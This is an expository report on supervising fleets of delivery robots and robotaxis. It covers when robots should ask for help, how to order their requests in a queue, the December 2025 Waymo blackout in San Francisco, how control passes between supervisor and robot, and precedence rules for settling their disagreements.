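Yuan and colleagues sort a robot's choices into four groups: it acted and succeeded, acted and failed, asked when it needed to, or asked needlessly. A company should count both failed actions and needless requests, because changing the threshold for asking usually reduces one and increases the other. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, some methods that made the model reason step by step led to few wrong actions, but only because the model asked for help nearly every time.

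| Error | Signs in the log | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking too often | The supervisor approves the first proposal within seconds; the problem clears before the answer arrives; the same question comes from the same corner every day | The supervisor is approving without looking |
| Staying silent | The supervisor steps in without a request; the robot stands still or circles without asking; a complaint or collision follows a decision it made alone | The supervisor stepped in when the robot would have coped |

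Needless questions are easier to find, because every question leaves a record. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed each of 40 situations in simulation, with and without help. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. A delivery company could do the same with its recorded stops, if it has a good enough simulator.

Cases where a robot should have asked for help but didn't are harder to find, because if no harm results, they look the same in the log as good decisions. The company therefore has to review a random sample of the decisions its robots made without asking. If one in 100 of these is unsafe, a reviewer who checks 300 will find three on average, and has about a 5 percent chance of finding none. Reviewing only the decisions that led to complaints would miss a robot that crossed a cycle lane without looking when no cyclist was there.

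## Ordering the requests when several robots ask at once

A robot can estimate whether a question is worth the wait, but it can't tell how badly another robot needs the same supervisor. In the delivery team of six, the supervisor is busy about half the time when a new request arrives (an illustrative figure), so requests often have to wait, and the team needs a rule for which one the supervisor handles next. In queueing terms, the supervisor is a server and each request is a job that takes one interaction time.

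### Three rules for the same queue

Suppose three delivery robots are waiting when the supervisor becomes free. The one that asked first needs 90 seconds of help and is blocking an ambulance. The other two need 30 and 20 seconds, and are only making a meal late. Each second of delay costs 10 for the robot in front of the ambulance and 1 for each of the others, and a robot's delay lasts until it can move again. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

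| Rule | Order of jobs | Robots move again after | Total weighted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 90, 30, 20 | 90, 120 and 140 seconds | 900 + 120 + 140 = 1,160 |
| Shortest job first | 20, 30, 90 | 20, 50 and 140 seconds | 20 + 50 + 1,400 = 1,470 |
| Smith's rule | 90, 20, 30 | 90, 110 and 140 seconds | 900 + 110 + 140 = 1,150 |

Shortest job first gives the lowest average delay, 70 seconds compared with 117 for first come, first served. It is the best rule when delay is equally harmful for every robot, but here it leaves the ambulance waiting for 140 seconds.

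Smith's rule (1956) weights each job by how much a second of delay matters, then starts with the job that has the highest weight per second of service. That ratio is 10/90 = 0.11 for the robot blocking the ambulance, 1/20 = 0.05 for the 20-second job and 1/30 = 0.03 for the 30-second job. This order minimises the total weighted delay. Putting the 90-second job before the 20-second one delays a meal by 90 seconds, which adds 90 × 1 = 90 to the total. The opposite order delays the ambulance by 20 seconds, which adds 20 × 10 = 200. Any order that breaks the rule has two neighbouring jobs in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total.

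First come, first served does almost as well in this case, but only because the urgent robot happened to ask first. If it had asked last, the total would have been 1,480, the worst of all.

The estimates can be rough. The robot blocking the ambulance goes first if its weight is above 4.5 or, with a weight of 10, if its job takes less than 200 seconds. A few categories could therefore be enough, such as "beside a wall", "on a ramp" and "blocking an emergency crew". The robot may not recognise an ambulance, though, so its weight should depend on where it has stopped, and a phone call from the crew should move it to the front.

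Smith's rule assumes that the harm from waiting rises steadily. If the ambulance is still two and a half minutes away, doing the short jobs first harms nobody. The rule can also leave a long, unimportant job waiting indefinitely while new requests keep arriving. Increasing a job's weight as it waits prevents this.

An urgent request may also arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot. Finishing the current job first adds a penalty of 10 for every second it still needs. Breaking off adds a penalty of 90, because the other robot has to wait through the urgent 90-second job, plus perhaps 10 for the time the supervisor needs to reorient afterwards. The supervisor should therefore break off if the current job needs more than another 10 seconds.

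### Sending operators to robots before they get stuck

A queue contains only robots that have already asked for help. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) also consider sending an operator to a robot that is still moving but might soon fail. Their main example is a fleet delivering packages in a city. At each waypoint, a robot may get stuck, for instance in a pothole, and stay there until an operator frees it.

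In principle, a computer could find the best allocation for every possible state of the fleet. But if each of six robots has ten waypoints and can be either stuck or moving at each one, the fleet has about 86 million possible states. Dahiya and colleagues avoid searching all of them by treating the fleet as a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player chooses which few of many machines to play, and in the restless version the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them.

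The method gives each robot a score called the Whittle index. Suppose the company had to pay a fee for every moment of an operator's help. The index is the fee at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. Each free operator goes to the robot with the highest index.

Each robot's index depends only on that robot, so a larger fleet only adds more of the same small calculations. The method requires that raising the fee never turns a robot that should be left alone into one that should get help, and the paper's main contribution is a simple way to check this. In simulations, the index came close to the best possible allocation and did better than reacting to faults or looking one or two steps ahead.

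However, the calculation assumes that the operators are identical and that the robots don't affect one another. It also requires each robot's chances of failing with and without help, which a delivery company could estimate from its logs for a familiar kerb but not for a street that flooded ten minutes ago.

### The assumption of instant switching

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies fleets that learn from the help they receive. Whenever a person takes over a robot, the recording becomes training data for the whole fleet, so the intervention can be valuable even if that robot would have managed without it.

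Their method gives every robot a priority score and assigns each free person to the highest-scoring robot that no one is already helping. The version they recommend puts stuck robots first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots likely to get stuck soon. At first, it ignores stuck robots, because teaching a poorly trained fleet is more useful than restarting robots that will soon fail again.

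In simulations with 100 robots and 10 software supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the comparison methods. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot trained on their choices can be unsure even when it doesn't need help.

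They also assume that people have perfect situation awareness and can switch between robots instantly. If a delivery supervisor needs 10 seconds to understand each new scene, and the software moves them on after 5 seconds of useful work, they spend two-thirds of their time getting oriented. Fleet-DAgger does limit such frequent switching by setting a minimum length for each intervention. Two robots stopped at the same roadworks belong together in the queue, because a supervisor who has just dealt with the first will need much less time to understand the second's situation.

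### How ordering affects team size

Better ordering can let one person supervise more robots. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, tested an algorithm that orders the person's tasks so that robots can return to working alone sooner. In a simulated area survey, robots covered ground much faster with the algorithm than when tasks were handled first come, first served.

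Mau also found that the maximum team size depends on the ordering rule and on how much neglect and interaction times vary. The maximum was always at least as large as the usual fan-out estimate. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who treated their corrected estimate as an upper limit, but whether it does depends largely on how the maximum is defined. In the earlier queueing model, a supervisor with ten robots (the ideal fan-out) is still idle 17 percent of the time. Adding two robots would use some of that idle time and raise the average number of robots moving by about 0.75. It would also raise the average wait from 61 to 93 seconds, so a company that cares about blocked ramps would stop adding robots well before Mau's maximum.

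### Telling the supervisor where to look

Software could choose the next robot for the supervisor. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, using the maze game from Crandall and Cummings's earlier experiment. People had done best with four to six robots. Given eight, they could have ignored two, but only 3 of the 16 participants did.

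The researchers built a model of the game and used it to compute which kind of robot a person should serve first in each minute. Twelve new participants then played with eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, saw recommendations they could ignore, or had to serve the robots the software selected.

Scores didn't differ significantly. People took 1.6 seconds longer over each robot when the software selected it than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they first had to work out what was going on. They found the work less demanding when the software selected the robot, but 8 of the 12 liked this method least, and 8 preferred the recommendations. Several said the recommendations had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed.

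A small equipment change also made the model's predictions inaccurate. Between the two experiments, someone upgraded the computer, and the new mouse's more sensitive scroll wheel cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15. A delivery company's estimates could become inaccurate just as easily after a software update. With one supervisor and a fixed team, it seems best to show a suggested order and let the supervisor overrule it.

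Newer systems try to estimate urgency from the scene. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads a compact message from each car, listing the road layout, nearby objects and the car's planned path. The model writes a short explanation for the operator and scores the urgency from 0 to 10. A safe but inefficient plan should score 5, and an immediate danger should score 10.

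Peng and colleagues counted a score as a failure if it was lower than the human label or more than 2 points higher. The system failed in 12 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for a general model given the same information as text. They tested it only on recorded scenes, without operators, and made many of the bad plans by swapping in a different manoeuvre. The score also doesn't measure the consequences of delay. A car standing still in front of an ambulance might count as safe but inefficient, so a company would still need to add information about what the car is blocking.

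With several operators, the system also has to choose who answers each request. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes a nursing robot that can get help from a person in the room or a remote operator. The software learns what each person is good at, then assigns each problem based on those skills, the problem's urgency and how much work each person has already done. In simulation, the pair solved 95 percent of problems in time, compared with 78 percent when problems were assigned at random. Random assignment is a weak baseline here because some problems required someone to pick up an object the robot couldn't grasp, which a remote operator can't do.

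### When the best order depends on the whole queue

Smith's rule and the Whittle index both score each robot separately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that no such score can always give the best order if waiting agents might still find the answer themselves. The paper is about software agents that share one person, but a waiting robot can also find its own answer, for example when a van moves out of the way or a better view reveals a gap.

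In their example, task A is urgent, with a delay weight of 4, and has a 75 percent chance of being resolved without help. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10 percent chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If task C is also waiting, with a weight of 0.5, and can't be resolved without help, the person should answer B first, because A will probably be resolved in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

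Wang and colleagues' policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the person. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible and 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. Smith's rule is optimal, and the policy has no advantage over it, if only the person can supply the answers, all answers take equally long and the agents have no other work to do.

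A delivery company probably doesn't need the full calculation, but it needs to let robots withdraw questions they have solved, so that the supervisor doesn't open a camera view and find an empty pavement. Withdrawal won't necessarily reduce the supervisor's work, though. Wang and colleagues found that it can make it worthwhile for robots to ask early, and so increase the number of questions the supervisor answers.

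### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city while Waymo's robotaxis were carrying passengers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a remote person before they go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

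According to Waymo's testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars drove through dark intersections normally at first. As they met more dark intersections towards evening, the checks piled up and responses slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The city described the damage at a hearing on 2 March 2026, summarised by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo had told a state hearing in January that cars obstructed emergency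 vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The number of stalled cars is less certain. SFCTA puts it at more than 1,500, but *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. One car can stop several times, so if both figures come from the same data, fewer than 1,500 cars may have stalled.

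It's also unclear how much of the delay came from the queue alone. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (not the Smith of the queueing rule) suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also suggested that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage affected cellular networks. Waymo blames the backlog, and its later decision to build a triage system is consistent with Smith's suggestion about sorting but doesn't prove it.

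Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which breaks the assumption that jobs are independent. If car A is trapped behind car B, helping A first achieves nothing, so B's weight should include the delay to every vehicle stuck behind it. Software that handles each car's request separately would leave out that delay.

The robotics safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the rule that made so many cars request checks was in the software. Each check was a sensible precaution for one car, but applying the rule to a whole fleet on the same evening caused the problem.

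Waymo first gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. By the March hearing, it had added training for its emergency hotline staff and created a triage system for operational problems. The same surge had slowed responses on the hotline, and in one case city staff waited almost an hour. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

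### Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The figures are from two months after the blackout.

Several companies gave more detail in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Writing for the driverless truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) said in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck should remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its software matches each request with a free agent from a shared pool who has the right certification, and that the agent usually returns to the pool within seconds. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and emergency crews.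 Waymo also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

According to Tesla's letter, its operators also can't choose which car to connect to. Most of Crandall and colleagues' participants disliked a similar arrangement, but the lack of choice is probably less of a problem in a pool, where operators have no team of their own to keep track of.

On an ordinary day, 70 agents may be plenty. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The requests would keep about 25 agents busy on average. With so many cars, random ups and downs mostly cancel out, and the queue would almost never grow. (The request rates and answer times here and below are illustrative.)

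Suppose a blackout hits a city with 1,000 of these cars. Each car needs a check after every five minutes of driving, and each check takes an agent a minute because the scene is confusing. Even if all 70 agents do nothing else, they can answer only 70 requests a minute, which keeps 350 cars moving at any given time. The other 650 are stopped, and each stop lasts about nine minutes.

This city has only 14 cars per agent, a much better ratio than 43, but its streets are still full of stopped cars. The average ratio is not very informative because it leaves out how often the cars request help and whether they do so at the same time. A legal limit on vehicles per agent would have the same weakness.

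The example also shows why reducing requests can help more than adding staff. Keeping all 1,000 cars moving would take at least 167 agents. If each car needed a check only every 20 minutes, the cars would send at most 50 requests a minute, and the original 70 agents could handle them.

### Rules for overload

A company should write its overload rules in advance, since a supervisor with 650 stopped cars has no time to design them.

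Robots can decide alone on questions for which they already have a cautious default. A dark traffic signal is a reasonable candidate, because the car can treat it as a four-way stop. One supervisor can also answer for all the cars at once by confirming that the lights are out in a district, so that staff don't have to answer the same question hundreds of times. Waymo's outage update works in a similar way. If the agents' checks were catching real mistakes, though, removing them would reduce traffic jams at the risk of more collisions. Judging the change would require knowing how often an agent's answer differed from what the car would have done, which Waymo hasn't published.

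During overload, the delivery team's robots could be allowed to change streets without waiting for a veto. Entering the roadway should still require approval, however long the queue is. A robot that can't get approval should take its safe fallback, provided that this gets it out of the way rather than leaving it stopped in a traffic lane or on a ramp.

The supervisor can drop requests that no longer matter or that can wait until the next day, such as the checks Waymo's agents sometimes make on whether a car is clean. Software should merge duplicate questions and remove any that the robots have already solved. When it drops a request that a robot still needs answered, it also has to tell the robot to park, or the robot may keep waiting. Requests from robots that are blocking people should stay in the queue. Calls from emergency crews need their own staff so that a surge of routine checks can't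 delay them.

If there are still too many requests, the fleet has to shrink. The fan-out formula gives its maximum size. In the blackout example, cars drive for five minutes and then need one minute of help, so each agent can handle 5/1 + 1 = 6 cars and 70 agents can handle 420. Adding more cars only increases the number standing still.

The company should start removing vehicles before it reaches this limit. Suppose snow cuts the delivery robots' neglect time from 270 seconds to 90. By the same queueing model, the supervisor of six robots would be busy 95 percent of the time, and a stopped robot would wait 70 seconds on average. Parking three of them would reduce these figures to 65 percent and 18 seconds. The average number of robots moving would fall by less than one, because the six spent so much time waiting.

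Some fleets already have a rule like this. In its letter, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or moves work to another centre. A simulation of hospital robots offers some evidence that holding robots back can improve the service. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated deliveries using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German hospital. Staff had to load the robots, unload them and sometimes clean them. Under a dispatch rule designed to minimise lateness, 46 percent of robot trips began when every mobile transport worker was busy.

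Siwek and Świetlicka then allowed a robot to set off only if idle workers could serve it. This halved the robots' calls to staff and slightly reduced lateness, mostly because fewer robots went out. Using no robots gave the lowest average lateness, so the result partly reflects how little these robots helped. A delivery company whose robots make most of its deliveries would lose more by holding them back.

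To shrink the active fleet, the company can first stop accepting new orders, then park robots at the nearest safe place, and then bring them home a few at a time. Recalling the whole fleet at once would send every robot across the same dark intersections and cause another burst of requests.

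## Passing control to the supervisor and back

When a robot's request reaches the front of the queue, the supervisor can usually answer it with advice. Sometimes advice isn't enough, for example when a delivery robot has wedged a wheel against the kerb and can't find a way out. The supervisor then has to drive it, so control passes from the robot to the supervisor and back. A mistake in either transfer could leave the robot standing in the road, or moving with nobody in control.

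Driving also takes a lot of the supervisor's time. Suppose one stop in ten needs driving and takes 90 seconds instead of 30. The average interaction time rises to 36 seconds, and the ideal fan-out estimate falls from 10 robots to 8.5 (270/36 + 1, with illustrative times). The supervisor should therefore try advice before driving.

### A handover in six steps

The procedure below builds on the steps that experts described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). It adds an explanation from the robot, an explicit check of who has control, and a new plan before the robot sets off.

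1. The robot stops in a stable position, out of people's way if possible. If it keeps rolling while the supervisor opens the camera view, the scene changes before they have understood it.
2. The robot reports why it stopped and what it has tried, such as "rear wheel stuck, reversed twice". Without this, the supervisor may waste time reversing it again.
3. The supervisor looks around before touching the controls. The screen should show how old the video is, because a frozen picture of an empty pavement looks just like a live one.
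4. The supervisor requests control, the robot stops following its own plan, and the screen confirms that the supervisor is driving. Without this confirmation, the supervisor might wait for the robot to move while its software waits for a command.
5. The supervisor drives the robot only as far as a place where it can continue alone.
6. The robot makes a new plan from its current position and displays it. The supervisor approves the plan, the robot confirms that it is driving itself, and the supervisor watches it set off. A robot that resumed its old plan might turn round and head for a waypoint on the wrong side of the van.

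One expert stressed that the vehicle must tell the supervisor when it can drive itself again. Otherwise, the supervisor may press "return control" and turn to another vehicle while this one still cannot drive itself.

The controls can also make it clearer who is driving. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction robot whose operator can override its movements during shared tasks by engaging a grip on the controller. When no override is active, the robot runs its own program. A delivery robot should instead stop when the supervisor lets go, because otherwise a supervisor who reaches for the phone could send it into the road.

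### How long a takeover takes

Much of the evidence on takeover times comes from drivers inside automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews these studies and finds an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they have been busy with something else. At an assumed walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, a delivery robot would travel about 4 metres in 2.72 seconds and 27 metres in 19.79 seconds, so it makes sense for the robot to stop before handing over control.

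A remote supervisor will probably need longer to take over than a driver, who can look up and see the road directly. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that remote operators see the scene only through sensors and a screen, with a delay in both directions. It also cites earlier research in which people watching remote video had trouble orienting themselves and identifying objects. A supervisor of six robots may also have been watching a different street a moment earlier.

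A quick takeover can still be a poor one. Studies summarised in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with poorer situation awareness were slower to press a takeover button, but better awareness didn't reliably shorten the whole takeover or improve the driving that followed. Mental stress and workload seemed to matter more for quality. These studies also involved drivers inside cars, but the result suggests that a supervisor at the end of a difficult hour could take over promptly and still drive badly.

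A delivery company that times its supervisors' first commands should also count bumps, sudden stops and robots that need help again within a minute. If the robot is standing somewhere safe, the supervisor can take a few extra seconds to look around.

### Who may start a transfer

The robot should be able to request a transfer, and the supervisor should be able to start one without being asked, because a robot in trouble doesn't always detect the problem. It is less clear whether the robot should also be able to take control back from the supervisor.

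*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) gives the human more authority than the robot. In this model, time passes in short steps. At each step, the human and the robot can each do nothing or signal that control should change hands:

| Who has control | Only the human signals | Only the robot signals | Both signal |
|---|---|---|---|
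| Human | Human keeps control | Human keeps control | Robot gets control |
| Robot | Human gets control with probability p | Robot keeps control | Human gets control |

The human can therefore override the robot alone, though the attempt may fail, but control returns to the robot only if both agree. The two share one goal, which is to minimise the total of these costs:

total cost = final cost + sum over all steps of (running cost + h if the human signals + a if the robot signals)

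The running cost includes energy use and distance from the target, among other things, and depends on who has control. The switching costs, h and a, represent the burden and risk of a transfer, such as the effort of turning to a new scene.

Suppose the robot has control, and the future cost would be D higher if it kept control than if the human took over. An override by the human alone reduces the cost by pD on average but adds h, so it is better than doing nothing if pD is greater than h. If the human and the robot both signal, the transfer is certain, which reduces the cost by D but adds h + a. This is better than the human overriding alone if (1 − p)D is greater than a.

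Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model with h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. They scaled both costs by the size of the robot's error, which is 1 here. If p is 0.7, the robot should keep control while D is below 0.43, the human should override alone between 0.43 and 0.67, and both should signal above 0.67. If p is 0.3, a lone override is too likely to fail, so the robot should keep control until D reaches 0.5, and then both should signal. Overriding alone can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here.

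When p is low, the rule printed in the paper transfers control too early. With p at 0.3, for example, it recommends a joint transfer once D passes 0.29, although the transfer costs 0.5. A company using the model should compare the costs directly.

The meaning of p is also unclear. Banik and Hovakimyan describe it as the chance that the human intervenes, but in their equations it is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For the delivery team, it might be the chance that the supervisor is free to step in. With six robots, the supervisor is free about 44 percent of the time (an illustrative figure), which is below the 0.6 threshold. If the switching costs were similar, a robot in trouble should request a transfer rather than rely on the supervisor to notice and override it.

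### How Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the switching rule in a simulation with no human participants. The simulated drone could only move up and down and had three seconds to descend to a target height. The "human" was a control program that corrected errors quickly but incurred a high penalty, and the "robot" was a slower program with a lower penalty. Banik and Hovakimyan set p by hand to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end, and gave these values to the switching rule.

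Over 1,000 simulated descents, the average total cost was 40.5 with the model's rule, 6 percent lower than when the human program always had control (43.2) and 11 percent lower than when the robot program did (45.6). A simpler rule, which gave the human program control whenever the error exceeded a fixed threshold, had the highest cost, 55.3. Only one threshold was tested, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

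The model's rule switched control 1.8 times on average within those three seconds. A real driver takes nearly that long to take over once, so the savings are weak evidence of what real supervisors would gain. The model is more useful as a list of factors to weigh before transferring control. It shows, for instance, that taking over may not be worthwhile even when a robot is doing slightly worse than a person would.

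### When operator and software keep taking control back

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studied real operators who each controlled one robot, either steering it with a joypad or clicking on a destination and letting it drive there. In human-initiative control, only the operator could switch between these modes. In mixed-initiative control, the software could also switch modes without the operator's agreement.

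The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed a planner would predict from a map without unexpected obstacles. If the robot stayed too far below that speed, the software switched modes. An early version with a fixed threshold switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version used less abrupt criteria and didn't switch while the robot was reversing, since a reversing robot is often recovering from a problem.

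The first experiment was a simulation with 16 people. In one part of the course, noise disrupted the robot's sensors, and in another the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. With mixed-initiative control, participants finished in 374 seconds on average, compared with 419 seconds with human-initiative control, and rated the workload lower. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful."

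However, the human-initiative results came from the same people on the same course seven months earlier, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. A third mode, in which only the software could switch, is a fairer comparison because it was tested in the same sessions as mixed-initiative control. People took 392 seconds in that mode, so letting them switch as well saved about 18 seconds.

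The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people searched offices for hazard signs and for toy animals that stood in for disaster victims. This time, each person tried all the modes in the same experiment, in varying order:

| Average per trial | Joypad only | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366 seconds | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |
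| Switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than the joypad alone. Mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from either, so the advantage seen in the simulation disappeared.

Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. For example, an operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software, whose goal was still the middle of the room, would detect a lack of progress and switch to self-driving. The operator would then take control back to finish reading, and the software could switch again. The software made only 3.4 of the 15.1 switches, but people made the other 11.7, more than the 9.1 they made when only they could switch, which fits this explanation.

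People also took longer in trials where the software switched more often. The conflicts may have slowed them down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

### Remedies for repeated switching

The software already had a lockout of a couple of seconds after each switch, but this didn't prevent the conflicts because an operator reading a sign or steering through a narrow gap needs more time. A longer lockout might help, but it would also delay useful switches. Clear announcements didn't prevent the conflicts either. In the simulation, the software announced each switch with an alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message, and Chiou and colleagues used the same interface with the real robot.

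They suggest giving the software more information about what the operator is trying to do, having it explain its switches, and letting either side refuse a transfer. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) likewise attributes the cycle of overriding to operators being unable to communicate their intentions. It proposes software that estimates the operator's destination and a way for the operator to state it directly.

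*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) tested a version that accounts for the operator's attention and intended destination. In a simulation with 13 people, it had roughly half as many conflicts as Chiou and colleagues' software, and fewer collisions. This is promising, but the earlier software also worked well in simulation and then had problems in a real building.

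A simpler remedy for the delivery team would be to follow the rule in Banik and Hovakimyan's model and never let a robot take control from an active supervisor. The robot can display "Ready to drive" and wait. However, it would then no longer keep working when the operator is distracted, which is one benefit of mixed-initiative control. If the supervisor gives no commands for, say, 10 seconds, the robot could ask whether to resume, and take its safe fallback if nobody answers.

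### Tesla's limits on remote driving

Operators of Tesla's robotaxis take over in stages. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter dated March 2026 that its cars normally drive themselves and that operators may drive them only as a last resort. Operators first try options such as advising the car, changing its route or moving it a short distance forwards or backwards.

An operator can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its software grants access. The software then limits the car's acceleration and its speed, to 10 miles per hour. It also checks the connection and the car's systems before accepting commands. According to another answer in the same letter, however, direct control can begin only from a standstill. The letter contains no explanation of the difference.

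Low speeds reduce the effect of delays. Waymo's letter gives a quarter of a second as the typical one-way delay for its staff abroad. If video and commands each take that long, a car travels about half a metre during the round trip at 2 mph and about 2.2 metres at 10 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time. Tesla's letter doesn't give a figure for its delay.

Tesla says remote takeover lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The letter doesn't describe how the operator returns control, or what the car does if the connection fails while the operator is driving.

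Waymo's staff can't steer its cars freely, but a specially trained team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles, to get it from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. A company that rarely needs people to drive its robots could start with a few fixed movements like these, which are easier to test than free steering.

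### When the connection fails

A lost connection is less dangerous when the supervisor only gives advice. Waymo says its cars can continue safely to a suitable place and pull over. Motional says its cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and that it can send staff if nobody can solve the problem remotely. Both companies are describing how their cars should behave. During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars stood at intersections while waiting for answers instead of pulling over.

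Advice sent over an unstable connection can also arrive after the scene has changed. Zoox says its cars ignore guidance that conflicts with what is around them, and May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands. A delivery company could use both protections, since the first could fail if a robot's sensors miss a cyclist, and the second would not block a recent command that is wrong.

If the connection fails while the supervisor is driving, the robot has to respond by itself. For example, each driving command could expire after half a second, so that the robot brakes if no new one arrives. At walking pace, it would travel about 70 centimetres before braking (both figures are illustrative). But stopping may be a poor fallback in the middle of a road. Before the supervisor drives a robot off the pavement, the robot's software should have a route back that the robot can follow alone if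 its sensors show the route is clear.

Confirmations don't fully solve this problem, because they can also get lost. If the supervisor returns control and the robot's reply never arrives, the robot may be driving itself while the supervisor's screen still shows that they have control. Adding a reply to the reply leaves the same problem, because whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived. The robot should stay still until it has received every message it needs, and the supervisor's screen should show "control unknown" when a reply is missing. When the connection returns, the supervisor should look at the scene again before anyone moves the robot.

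It is better to check the connection before the handover. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for robots exploring places like caves, where radio works only over short distances. A robot can get help only while a chain of other robots links it to the operator, and the chain must hold until the task is finished. In one demonstration, two robots relayed video and commands so that the operator could use a third to open a door. If there aren't enough robots for the chain, the operator moves closer. Between requests, at least one robot must return to the operator within a set time to report progress and any need for help.

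The relay robots can't explore while they maintain the chain, so each request takes up several robots as well as the operator. Delivery robots in a city can usually rely on a mobile network, but they pass through places with poor reception. A robot that can still move should go to a spot with a better signal before it requests a handover. If it is stuck where the video keeps freezing, the supervisor should send someone to fetch it instead of trying to drive it.

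## Settling disagreements between supervisor and robot

The supervisor and the robot can disagree about what to do even when it is clear who has control. For example, the supervisor might tell a delivery robot to cross a street just as its sensors detect a cyclist. Consent rules and vetoes divide up decisions in advance, so they can't settle a conflict that arises after the supervisor has given an instruction. The team also needs a precedence rule, which determines whose judgment the robot follows.

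### Four precedence rules

The simplest rule is that the human always prevails. This works best when the robot's software cannot represent the situation, as can happen when a firefighter waves the robot across a road that its map marks as closed, or when steam from a drain looks like a wall to its sensors. The rule also makes the robot easy to predict, which helps a supervisor who is watching five others. But the robot then carries out every mistake the supervisor makes, including commands sent to the wrong robot by a misclick.

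Under a refusal rule, the robot follows instructions unless it judges them unsafe. The rule works best for dangers that the robot measures better than a person watching video, such as the speed of an approaching cyclist.

Under a caution rule, the robot takes the more cautious option, whoever proposed it. The rule suits a robot that can stand safely on the pavement for a minute, because a needless stop then does little harm. It doesn't help much when stopping is dangerous. If a robot halfway across a road proposes stopping for an obstacle and the supervisor wants it to reach the far kerb, it isn't obvious which choice is more cautious.

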